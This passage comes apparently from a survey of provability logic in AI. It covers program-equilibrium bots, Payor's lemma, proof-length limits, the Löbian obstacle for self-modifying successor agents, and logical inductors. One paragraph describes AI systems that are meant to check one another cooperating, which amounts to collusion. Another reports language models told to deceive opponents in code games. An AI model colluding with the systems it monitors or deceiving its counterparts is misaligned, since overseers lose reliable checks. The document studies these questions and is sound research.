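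His 2022 note shows that this program also cooperates with proof-based ones. T can prove that if FairBot cooperates with the ε-grounded program, the ε-grounded program cooperates too, whether by chance or by copying. Since FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the ε-grounded program cooperates, T can also prove that if such a proof exists, the ε-grounded program cooperates. By Löb's theorem, T then proves that the ε-grounded program cooperates, so FairBot cooperates as well. CIMCIC and PrudentBot also cooperate with it, provided PrudentBot tolerates an opponent that cooperates with a defector with probability ε. Any two of these four programs form a cooperative equilibrium, but all of them defect against Tennenholtz's program. The proofs assume unbounded provability. For PrudentBot, the previous problem returns once both searches have the same limit.

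### Payor's lemma

James Payor found an argument for cooperation that does not need Löb's theorem. Payor's lemma states that if T proves □(□x → x) → x, then T proves x.

1. If x is true, then so is □x → x. T can therefore turn any proof of x into a proof of □x → x, which gives □x → □(□x → x).
2. Together with the assumption, this gives □x → x.
3. Line 2 is a theorem, so T proves □(□x → x).
4. The assumption now gives x.

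The argument uses neither a self-referring sentence nor D3, so a bounded version is easy. Let x depend on k, and give the outer box a limit b(k) and the inner box a limit a(k). Line 1 works if b(k) is at least a(k) plus a suitable multiple of log k, and line 3 then works for large k. The expansion function does not appear, because T never has to verify a proof inside another proof.

To apply the lemma, let x be "both programs cooperate", and let each program cooperate if it finds a proof of □_{a(k)} x → x with at most b(k) symbols. Two such programs cooperate when k is large. But such a program may also cooperate with one that always defects. In that case x is false, so □_{a(k)} x → x is equivalent to the claim that x has no proof of at most a(k) symbols. PA can derive this from its own bounded consistency. If b(k) is larger than Pudlák's polynomial bound, the program finds the derivation,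 cooperates and gets 0.

A different choice of limits avoids this. Let A_k try every i up to k, and cooperate if it finds a proof of at most i symbols that

if "A_k cooperates" has a proof of at most i′ symbols, the opponent cooperates,

where i′ is a little more than E(i). Once A_k has found such a proof, T can verify it and conclude within i′ symbols that A_k cooperates. The condition is therefore true, and if T is sound, the opponent cooperates.

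Two programs of this kind, A and B, still cooperate if their limits are large. Suppose "A cooperates" has a proof of at most i′ symbols. Adding a few symbols turns this into a proof of "if B's cooperation has a short proof, A cooperates". B searches for such a proof, so it finds this one and cooperates. This reasoning takes only about log k symbols, so A finds it. The argument does not need Löb's theorem, but E reappears because the programs must be unexploitable.

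### Populations and language models

Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations of eight programs in which more successful programs became more common. From random starting mixtures, every population reached full cooperation, even though mutual defection is also an equilibrium. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player uses FairBot with a probability of at least 1/9. These simulations assume that the short consistency proofs do not exist. If they do exist, 95.9% of the populations reach full cooperation. Other sets of programs could behave differently.

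In a second experiment, each program received only a probability distribution over possible opponents. It cooperated if the total probability of the opponents it would cooperate with exceeded a threshold. With the threshold at 80%, every equilibrium was mutual defection when the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, but full cooperation appeared at 48%. FairBot can be exploited here because the real opponent may not be one of those it proved cooperative. Duclaux and colleagues regard such cooperation as a risk when the programs are AI systems meant to check one another, since it would then be collusion.

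Language models can write programs for such games, but the programs do not come with proofs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had models write Python programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a game about collecting coins. Before each rewrite, a model could read its opponent's previous program. Models told to deceive their opponents where useful did not substantially outperform them.

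Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also tested how well models understand such code. A model was given one of 239 strategies and had to predict whether that strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden. Newer models may do better, but a program that relied on predictions with this error rate would sometimes cooperate with a defector. The test also leaves out the case that makes FairBot difficult, in which the opponent's choice depends on the prediction itself.

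## Do proof-length limits remove the Löbian obstacle?

FairBot looks for a proof of one fact about its opponent. An agent that builds a successor needs a more general proof, because it has to rely on conclusions the successor has not reached yet. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed that Löb's theorem obstructs such a proof, and named the problem the Löbian obstacle.

### A successor needs a weaker theory

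*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* announced a draft paper about AI systems that modify themselves. The paper models these systems as "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats.

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, an online essay, uses two agents to explain the problem. A reasons in a theory T and builds B, which also reasons in T. B may act only after finding a T-proof that its action achieves the goal. Suppose the agents control the gates of a reservoir, and the goal is to keep the water below a certain level at every time step. For each plan b, let Safe(b) be the sentence that b achieves this goal.

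A also acts only on proofs, so before it builds B it needs a T-proof that B's plans will be safe. A can prove from B's code that B carries out b only if □Safe(b), but to conclude that b is safe it also needs □Safe(b) → Safe(b). By Löb's theorem, T proves this implication only if it proves Safe(b), and A is building B because it doesn't know in advance which plans are safe.

A can prove the missing step if B uses a weaker theory. PA proves the consistency of each of its finite fragments, and consistency is enough for sentences like Safe(b), which state that something holds at every time step. An agent that reasons in PA could therefore build a successor that reasons in IΣ_1000, which could build one that reasons in IΣ_999, and so on. But each successor can prove less than its builder, and the chain ends after about a thousand generations.

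The essay calls it too pessimistic to assume that B might output any formula, but accepts the assumption for the sake of argument. The obstacle does not depend on this assumption, because if there is even one plan b for which T does not prove Safe(b), T does not prove □Safe(b) → Safe(b) either.

The obstacle only affects proofs that A has not seen. As a commenter on the essay points out, A can accept any particular proof that B shows it, and it can trust B if it can simulate B's reasoning beforehand. A could also check every proof before B acts, but then B could never act without A. The same problem arises when A decides whether to trust its own future reasoning.

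Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, still cite Löb's theorem as the source of "serious obstacles" for tiling agents that rely on proofs, and they study agents that maximize expected utility instead.

### Are bounded agents exempt?

One response is that the obstacle affects only idealized agents. Löb's theorem assumes that T's theorems include everything that follows from them. A program that considers only proofs of up to a million symbols does not meet this condition, since it may find proofs of φ and φ → ψ whose combination into a proof of ψ exceeds the limit.

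A better argument for the same conclusion is that T proves □_n φ → φ for every φ and every fixed n. If B accepts only proofs of at most n symbols, this is all A needs.

The usual reply is that Löb's theorem has bounded versions, such as the parametric theorem. Critch describes the original theorem as ruling out a kind of "self-trust". He expected many more of its consequences, perhaps all of provability logic, to have resource-bounded versions.

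Both arguments omit A's own limit on proof length. A proof of □_n φ → φ always exists, but A can use one only if it is short enough for A to write down, and a proof by exhaustive check is too long.

### The price of trusting n symbols

No one seems to have published an estimate of this length, but one follows from the bounds on bounded consistency. Let U be T with the extra axiom ¬φ.

1. Suppose T proves □_n φ → φ in m symbols. With ¬φ as an axiom, U can then prove ¬□_n φ in only slightly more than m symbols.
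2. A T-proof of φ gives a contradiction in U in one more step. Conversely, given a contradiction in U, we can write "¬φ →" in front of every line and fill in a few steps. This gives a T-proof that ¬φ implies a contradiction, and hence a T-proof of φ. The result is longer than the original by some constant factor a.
3. So if φ has no T-proof of at most n symbols, U has no contradiction of at most about n/a symbols. U can prove this for all n at once and then substitute a particular n, using about log n symbols. The proof from step 1 therefore leads to a proof of Con_U(n/a) in U that is hardly any longer.
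4. If T does not prove φ, U is consistent. Friedman's lower bound applies to U, so m is at least n^ε for some ε > 0 and all large n.
5. If T is sequential and has finitely many axioms, the same is true of U. By Pudlák's upper bound, U then has a polynomial-length proof of its own consistency up to slightly more than n symbols, and ¬□_n φ follows. Writing "¬φ →" in front of every line turns this into a T-proof of □_n φ → φ of polynomial length.

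Pudlák uses the connection in step 2 in his proof of Hrubeš's theorem, though not to ask what an agent can trust.

The constants depend on φ. If ¬φ has 1,000 symbols and the lines of a proof average 100, writing ¬φ in front of every line makes the proof about eleven times as long, not counting the extra steps. Abbreviations like those in Critch's system would reduce the added length to a few symbols per line.

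If T proves φ with a proof of p symbols, □_n φ → φ follows in a few more steps, so the whole proof has about p symbols plus a multiple of log n. Apart from this log n term, the proof length grows with n only for plans that T cannot prove safe, which B will never carry out. A has to write the long proofs anyway, because it cannot tell which plans these are without doing B's work itself.

Pudlák's truth definitions also let A prove a single statement that covers all of B's possible plans, so A does not need a separate proof for each one.

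Let Trust(n) be the sentence that every universal sentence, such as Safe(b), is true if it has a T-proof of at most n symbols. Pudlák's method gives a T-proof of Trust(n) whose length is polynomial in n. Because 0 = 1 counts as a universal sentence, Trust(n) implies Con_T(n), which says that 0 = 1 has no T-proof of at most n symbols. The shortest T-proof of Trust(n) therefore cannot be much shorter than that of Con_T(n).

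### One proof for all limits, or one for each

These polynomial-length proofs are consistent with Critch's theorem. Critch assumes that a single T-proof establishes □_{f(k)} p(k) → p(k) for all k, whereas Pudlák's method gives a separate proof, with its own truth definition, for each n.

For example, let p(k) be the false sentence k ≠ k. For each k, T proves □_k(k ≠ k) → k ≠ k, which amounts to T's bounded consistency. If a single proof covered every k, the parametric theorem would give a T-proof of k ≠ k for all large k, and T would be inconsistent.

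Using a separate proof for each k avoids this only if the proofs are also long. Suppose T had unrelated proofs of □_k p(k) → p(k) for different values of k, each with only (log k)² symbols. If the expansion function is squaring, verifying one of them takes about (log k)^4 symbols, which is less than k once k exceeds 65,536. By the bounded Löb theorem with two separate limits, T would then prove p(k) for all large k, just as it would if a single proof covered every case. With this expansion function, a proof of □_k p(k) → p(k) for a false p(k) therefore needs at least about √k symbols.

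A can still have a general method for justifying successors. It could write a program that takes n and prints Pudlák's proof of Con_T(n), and prove that the program always works. But, as with Artemov's selector proofs, this does not give a proof of Con_T itself, so A would still have to run the program for each new limit and spend resources on the proof it prints.

### A successor with a limit of a billion symbols

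Suppose that B accepts proofs of up to 10^9 symbols, that T is sequential with finitely many axioms, and that proofs may use Rosser's C-rule. The base-2 logarithm of 10^9 is about 30, so Pudlák's lower bound of n/(log n)² gives about 1.1 million symbols. The upper bound is a constant times 10^9. If A's own limit is also 10^9, it may or may not be able to justify B, depending on constants that nobody has calculated. (The expansion bound that Duclaux and colleagues verified in Lean, a polynomial of degree 16, would guarantee a price of only about four symbols.)

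A parent with a stronger theory can use a much shorter proof. If A has Con_T as an axiom, it only has to substitute the numeral for 10^9, which has 30 binary digits and takes about 180 symbols. The table compares several pairs of theories. The first two rows use the assumptions above, and all the numbers ignore constants.

| Parent's theory | Successor's theory | Price of proving the successor's theory consistent up to n symbols | Price for n = 10^9 |
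|---|---|---|---|
| T | T | between n/(log n)² and a multiple of n | 1.1 million to a billion |
| T + Con_T | T | a multiple of log n | a few hundred |
| PA | PA + slow consistency | at most polynomial in n | depends on the polynomial |
| T | T + Con_T | more than any polynomial in n, if CON^N+ is true | unknown |

B's theory has to be weaker than A's if there is no limit on proof length, but with a limit it can be the same or even somewhat stronger, as Freund and Pakhomov's theorem about slow consistency shows. Bounded consistency alone is enough for A if A can refute every unsafe plan by a short calculation, because a proof that such a plan is safe would then yield a proof of a contradiction that is not much longer.

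The shorter proof in the second row is available for only one generation. B reasons in T, without the axiom Con_T, so it needs the full-length proof for its own successor. A commenter on *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* makes a similar point about adding a belief that a logic is sound: an agent with this belief can trust agents that use the original logic, but not agents that share the belief. A could start with ten consistency axioms, each covering T together with the axioms before it, and so use the shorter proofs for ten generations. After that, its descendants would reason in T alone.

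### Chains of successors

Suppose each agent must prove its successor trustworthy within its own proof-length limit. If an agent needs c·n symbols to prove that proofs of up to n symbols can be trusted, for some c above 1, then an agent with limit N can justify only a successor with a limit of at most N/c. All the agents use the same theory, but their limits shrink with each generation. The table shows how many generations are possible if the first agent has a limit of 10^12 symbols and an agent needs a limit of at least 10^6 to be useful.

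| Price of trusting n symbols | Limit of the first successor | Number of useful successors |
|---|---|---|
| n² | 10^6 | 1 |
| 10·n | 10^11 | 6 |
| 2·n | 5 × 10^11 | 19 |
| 1.01·n | 9.9 × 10^11 | 1,388 |

If an agent could justify a successor with proof-length limit n using a proof shorter than n, each successor could have a higher limit than the agent before it. Pudlák's lower bound does not rule this out. If the shortest such proof had length n/(log n)², an agent with a limit of 10^9 could justify a successor with a limit of about 1.6 × 10^12, which could justify one with a limit of about 4.5 × 10^15.

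But no agent in the line could prove that the limits can keep growing this way. Suppose T contains enough induction, as PA does, and proves that, for every n above some n_0, Trust(n) has a T-proof of fewer than n symbols.

1. Trust(n) is itself a universal sentence. If Trust(n − 1) holds, every universal sentence with a proof of at most n − 1 symbols is true, and this includes Trust(n).
2. T can prove Trust(n_0) separately, since n_0 is a particular number.
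3. By induction, T proves Trust(n) for every n from n_0 on. It follows that 0 = 1 has no T-proof of any length.
4. T has therefore proved its own consistency, which is impossible if T is consistent.

So any general method that T can verify must sometimes produce a proof of at least n symbols. This includes Pudlák's construction when an agent uses it to prove Trust(n). Shorter proofs might exist for particular values of n, but an agent could not rely on finding one for every later generation. The argument does not rule out proofs of exactly n symbols, which would let an agent justify a successor with the same limit.

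### Proof length and search time

Symbols may be the wrong thing to count. At one byte per symbol, a proof of 10^9 symbols is a one-gigabyte file, which an ordinary computer can write quickly. But searching all strings of that length is impossible, so an agent's main constraint is probably the time it takes to find proofs.

Trust seems to take little work by this measure, because A can construct Pudlák's proof directly instead of searching for it. Suppose A has enough time to try all of the roughly 2.5 × 10^30 strings of at most 100 symbols over a two-letter alphabet. Even if trusting a limit of n symbols required a proof of n^10 symbols, the proof for n = 100 would have 10^20 symbols, and A could write it in a tiny fraction of that time.

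However, A would then be acting on a proof far longer than 100 symbols. If B may also act on long proofs that it constructs, A has to trust those proofs too. The relevant n is the length of the longest proof B may act on, however B obtains it, so the limits still shrink from one generation to the next.

A designer can avoid the shrinking by not requiring each generation to justify the next. Every agent in the line acts only on T-proofs of at most n symbols, except that it may build exact copies of itself without a proof. A parent with a larger limit can prove Trust(n) once and prove, by induction on generations, that every copy follows the same rule. If universal sentences like Safe(b) cover all the actions, these proofs are enough for a line of any length. But the copies do not decide whether to trust their successors and can never improve their own design, so this approach gives up much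 of what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted to model.

### Successors that search further than their makers

The other objection is that A may want B because B can do more than A. The essay, for instance, has A delegate proofs to subordinates with more computing power. Suppose A has a limit of 10^9 symbols and wants a successor with a limit of 10^15. The lower bound of n/(log n)² implies that A needs about 4 × 10^11 symbols to justify this successor, 400 times its own limit. A cannot do this in its own theory unless the constants are very favourable.

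More computing power can also mean finding proofs of the same length faster. A could justify a successor with much better search methods without needing a longer proof, because Trust(n) covers every proof of at most n symbols, however hard it is to find.

How much this helps depends on whether useful proofs fit within the limit. At 50 characters per line, the Lean development by Duclaux and colleagues has about 8 million symbols, though the full proofs would be longer because Lean fills in many steps automatically. A limit of 10^9 symbols may therefore be enough for a lot of mathematics. But for theorems that have short proofs only with a new axiom, a successor would need a stronger theory than its parent's. If the new axiom is Con_T and CON^N+ is true, no polynomial in n bounds the length of the T-proofs that the parent would need to justify such a successor.

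## Trusting one's own reasoning without proving it sound

An agent can also act on probabilities, as the expected-utility maximizers in Demski and colleagues' 2025 work do. Such an agent can rely on its successor without proving that the successor's reasoning is sound, but it needs a sensible way to assign probabilities to sentences it has neither proved nor refuted. Standard probability theory does not provide one, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. Every theorem must then be as certain as 1 + 1 = 2, even if nobody has found its proof.

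Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, describe a computable process that assigns such probabilities and revises them every day.

### Prices for unproved sentences

The process uses a program that lists the theorems of a theory T over time. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem with a T-proof of at most n symbols. Each day the process gives every sentence a price between $0 and $1. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true, so a price of 75 cents amounts to a probability of 75%.

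Traders look for mistakes in the prices. If φ costs 40 cents and ¬φ costs 50 cents, a trader can buy one share of each for 90 cents and be sure to get $1, without knowing what φ means. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses have a limit but its possible gains do not. The possible values of its shares on a given day are determined by considering every assignment of truth values that is compatible, by propositional logic alone, with the theorems listed so far. A logical inductor is a process that no trader can exploit if it chooses its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

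A trader's orders must also vary continuously with the prices. Without this rule, there might be no stable price for a sentence that is true exactly if its own price today is below 50 cents, because a trader could buy it whenever it cost less than 50 cents and sell it otherwise. A continuous strategy that buys at low prices and sells at high ones does neither at some price in between.

Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that uses this fact. Each day, it combines the strategies of a growing number of traders into one. Each trader has a limited budget, and traders later in the list get less weight. The algorithm then searches for prices at which the combined strategy can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, whichever sentences turn out to be true. The combined strategy can therefore never gain more than $1 in total. Since it would gain without limit if any single trader could exploit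 the market, no trader can.

### Belief in bounded consistency

Let T be a consistent theory that can represent every computable function. For any logical inductor over T, the theorem on bounded consistency is:

For every computable function f and every ε > 0, there is a day N such that on every day n ≥ N, the probability of Con_T(f(n)) is above 1 − ε.

N depends on f and ε. With the algorithm above, no single N works for every f, because on any given day only finitely many sentences have a probability above 0.

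The theorem follows from a more general result. If an efficient program lists a theorem φ_n for each n, the probability of φ_n on day n tends to 1. The sentences Con_T(f(n)) meet this condition. T proves each of them by an exhaustive check, and they are quick to write down because they contain a description of f instead of the value f(n).

To prove the general result, suppose φ_n costs less than 1 − ε dollars on day n, for infinitely many n. A trader can buy a share on such a day, wait until φ_n appears on the list of theorems, and make a profit of at least ε. If the trader never holds more than one unproved share at a time, it risks at most $1, but its profits grow without limit. Since no such trader can exploit a logical inductor, the price of φ_n on day n must eventually stay at or above 1 − ε.

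A logical inductor can therefore assign a high probability to a bounded consistency sentence long before a proof of it appears. If f(n) = 2^n, the sentence for day 100 is Con_T(2^100). By Pudlák's lower bound for proofs with the C-rule, a T-proof of this sentence has at least about 10^26 symbols, ignoring constants. If the list on day n contains the theorems with proofs of at most n symbols, the sentence appears around day 10^26 at the earliest. But if N is at most 100, the inductor gives it a probability above 1 − ε on day 100.

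The same theorem holds for the bounded consistency of any other consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, even one stronger than T. If ZF is consistent, a logical inductor over PA comes to assign high probabilities to Con_ZF(f(n)). If CON^N+ is true, no polynomial in n bounds the length of PA's proofs of Con_ZF(n), but the inductor can assign high probabilities to these statements before their proofs are found.

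Garrabrant and colleagues find these two results unimpressive by themselves, because a program that assumed every theory was consistent until it found a contradiction would achieve them too. Unlike that program, a logical inductor learns to distrust inconsistent theories even if their shortest contradictions are very long. If an efficient program lists inconsistent theories S_1, S_2 and so on, the probability the inductor assigns on day n to S_n being inconsistent tends to 1.

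### Why this does not contradict Gödel

PA proves every sentence Con_PA(f(n)), so assigning each of them a high probability does not conflict with Gödel's theorem. But if PA's axioms are true, PA proves neither Con_PA nor its negation, so the probability of Con_PA converges to a number strictly between 0 and 1.

The probability of ¬Con_PA cannot fall to 0, because the possible gains of a trader starting with $1 would then have no limit. The trader would buy one share of ¬Con_PA when the price fell below 50 cents, another when it fell below 25 cents, and so on, never spending more than $1 in total. PA never refutes ¬Con_PA, so some assignment compatible with the list of theorems always makes each share worth $1.

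The inductor thus becomes nearly certain of each bounded consistency sentence without becoming nearly certain of the general one. The remaining probability goes to nonstandard models, where a contradiction can have nonstandard length. In 1964 Haim Gaifman proposed that a good reasoner should approach certainty about a universal sentence as it sees more of the sentence's instances. A logical inductor does not do this, and no computable process can if its probabilities must also be logically consistent in the limit.

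### What the guarantee costs

We can't tell from the theorem which day N is. If we change a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days, it is still a logical inductor, so a logical inductor could give every sentence a probability of 0 on day 23.

We also cannot compute, in general, how long to wait. Suppose a program could compute, for every theorem φ and every ε, a day after which the probability of φ stays above 1 − ε. We could then decide whether any given sentence φ is a theorem by running two searches at once. One looks for a T-proof of φ, and the other looks for an ε and a day, later than the computed one, on which the probability is at most 1 − ε. If φ is not a theorem, its probability converges to a limit below 1, so the second search succeeds. But no algorithm can decide which sentences are theorems of T.

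The known algorithm is also far too slow to use. To set prices for a day, it tries one list of prices after another and checks each against every assignment of truth values to the sentences involved. For 100 sentences, that is about 10^30 assignments per list. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the runtime as "abysmal" and present the algorithm as a theoretical model.

### Trusting later probabilities

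Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, claim that logical inductors "place strong trust in their own reasoning process". Roughly, the theorem behind this claim is that an inductor's current probability for a sentence φ_n, conditional on its assigning φ_n more than 95% on some later day, is at least 95%, with an error that vanishes as n grows. This resembles reflection, with a high future probability in place of a proof.

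Simple self-trust fails for some self-referential sentences. Let φ_n be the sentence "on day f(n), the probability of φ_n will be below 50%". If the later probability is 50% or more, φ_n is false, so conditional on that, the inductor should now assign φ_n a probability near 0. The exact theorem avoids this problem by using a condition that takes effect gradually as the later probability rises above the threshold.

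This is still far from a reason to let a successor act. Suppose that A, the agent that controls the reservoir, is a logical inductor, and that B carries out any plan b for which it gives Safe(b) a probability above 95%. The theorem is about A's own later probabilities, so it does not apply if B uses a different algorithm. Even if B is A on a later day, A can expect up to five in every hundred plans that B carries out to be unsafe. The theorem also allows any finite number of mistakes, and the decision to build a successor, which may be made only once, could be one of them.

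A must also compare what would happen under different choices. Once T proves that A will choose one plan, the inductor's probability that A chooses another tends to 0. Garrabrant and colleagues have no guarantee that the inductor's probabilities conditional on that other choice are reasonable.

### A belief held outside the theory

The essay discussed earlier, *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, still has A act on proofs but argues that A never needed to prove them sound. An agent that acts on T-proofs already assumes that T is sound whenever it applies a theorem to the world. According to the essay, this assumption belongs outside T because it is about how T's formulas relate to the things they describe. The assumption covers every T-proof, whoever finds it, so if A would act on its own T-proof that a plan is safe, it has the same reason to rely on one found by B. On this view, Löb's theorem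 is only a reminder that a theory cannot settle in advance whether it describes the world correctly.

A commenter objected that one can write this belief as an axiom. Let T′ be T with the added axiom that T is sound. An agent with the belief then behaves like an agent that reasons in T′, so it can trust agents that use T but not agents like itself. One could instead add the axiom that T together with this very axiom is sound, but the resulting theory is inconsistent unless T is very weak.

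The author answered that A does not need B to believe anything about soundness. A and B may both hold such a belief, but they accept only proofs in T, so B's other beliefs make no difference. B could even use an inconsistent extension of T, as long as it produced only valid T-proofs. The author accepted Löb's theorem and the proofs behind the obstacle, and disputed only their relevance. The commenter kept asking how the proposed agent would differ from the original one. If the belief about soundness does not affect how the agent chooses its actions, the obstacle remains, and if it does, A must also trust B's belief.

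This answer works as long as B only opens and closes gates. A believes that T is sound, so it can conclude that any plan with a T-proof of safety is safe. But suppose B wants to build a third agent, C, that also acts on T-proofs. To show that C will be safe, B needs the soundness of T, which it cannot prove in T. If B relies on its belief that T is sound, it is acting on an argument in T′, which A's belief in the soundness of T does not cover.

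One could avoid this by building the belief into the rule for action. Each agent would open gates only if it had a proof in T that doing so is safe, and would build a machine only if it had a proof in T that the machine follows this same rule. If T is sound, every machine in the line is safe, and none of them has to prove that T is sound. Unlike a line of exact copies, this allows successors with better designs. But the designer has to assume that T is sound, and no agent in the line can adopt a stronger theory.

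The author also wanted agents to test whether their logic describes the world correctly and to change it if it does not. The commenter doubted that this is possible in general, because an agent cannot check many of the relevant facts, such as uncomputable facts about numbers.

### An agent with a self-verifying theory

The commenter's exception for very weak theories suggests another design, in which A and B both use one of Willard's theories. The version based on PA has an axiom that no universal sentence and its negation both have tableau proofs in the theory. Suppose B acts only on tableau proofs and A wants to show that every plan with such a proof is safe.

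If such a plan b failed at time step x, a calculation would refute Safe(b), which would contradict the axiom. To apply this to every x at once, A's theory would have to prove that a number large enough to code the calculation always exists. It cannot prove this, for the same reason that it lacks D3. But if A considers only plans up to a certain size and the first million time steps, it can write out one number large enough to code all the calculations. The rest of the argument is a universal theorem of PA, and Willard's theory also proves that theorem.

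A can therefore show that B's plans will be safe for a million time steps, however long B's proofs are. The length of A's proof depends on how many symbols it takes to demonstrate a failure. If it takes a billion, A's proof must be very roughly a billion symbols long, even if B's own limit is 10^15. B can use the same argument for its successor, so the theory doesn't have to get weaker, and the proof limit doesn't have to get shorter. In PA, Löb's theorem would rule out a single argument that covers proofs of every length.

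The losses are considerable. Willard's theory does not prove that every number has a square, so A cannot prove in general that a program always finishes if its running time is quadratic in the number of digits of its input. The number that codes the record of the run may be too large for the theory to prove it exists. B must also avoid ordinary proofs with modus ponens in this theory, but it can still use an ordinary PA-proof of a universal sentence if it checks the code in a tableau proof.

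Successors also have more difficulty improving their theory. Suppose B's successor adds the true axiom that any two numbers have a product. If the self-referring axiom still covers only the old theory, the new theory is consistent but no longer implies that its own proofs can be trusted. If the successor updates the self-referring axiom to cover the new theory, the new theory is inconsistent.

Pakhomov's set theory would let the agents use modus ponens, but agents using this theory could not prove that every time step has a next one.
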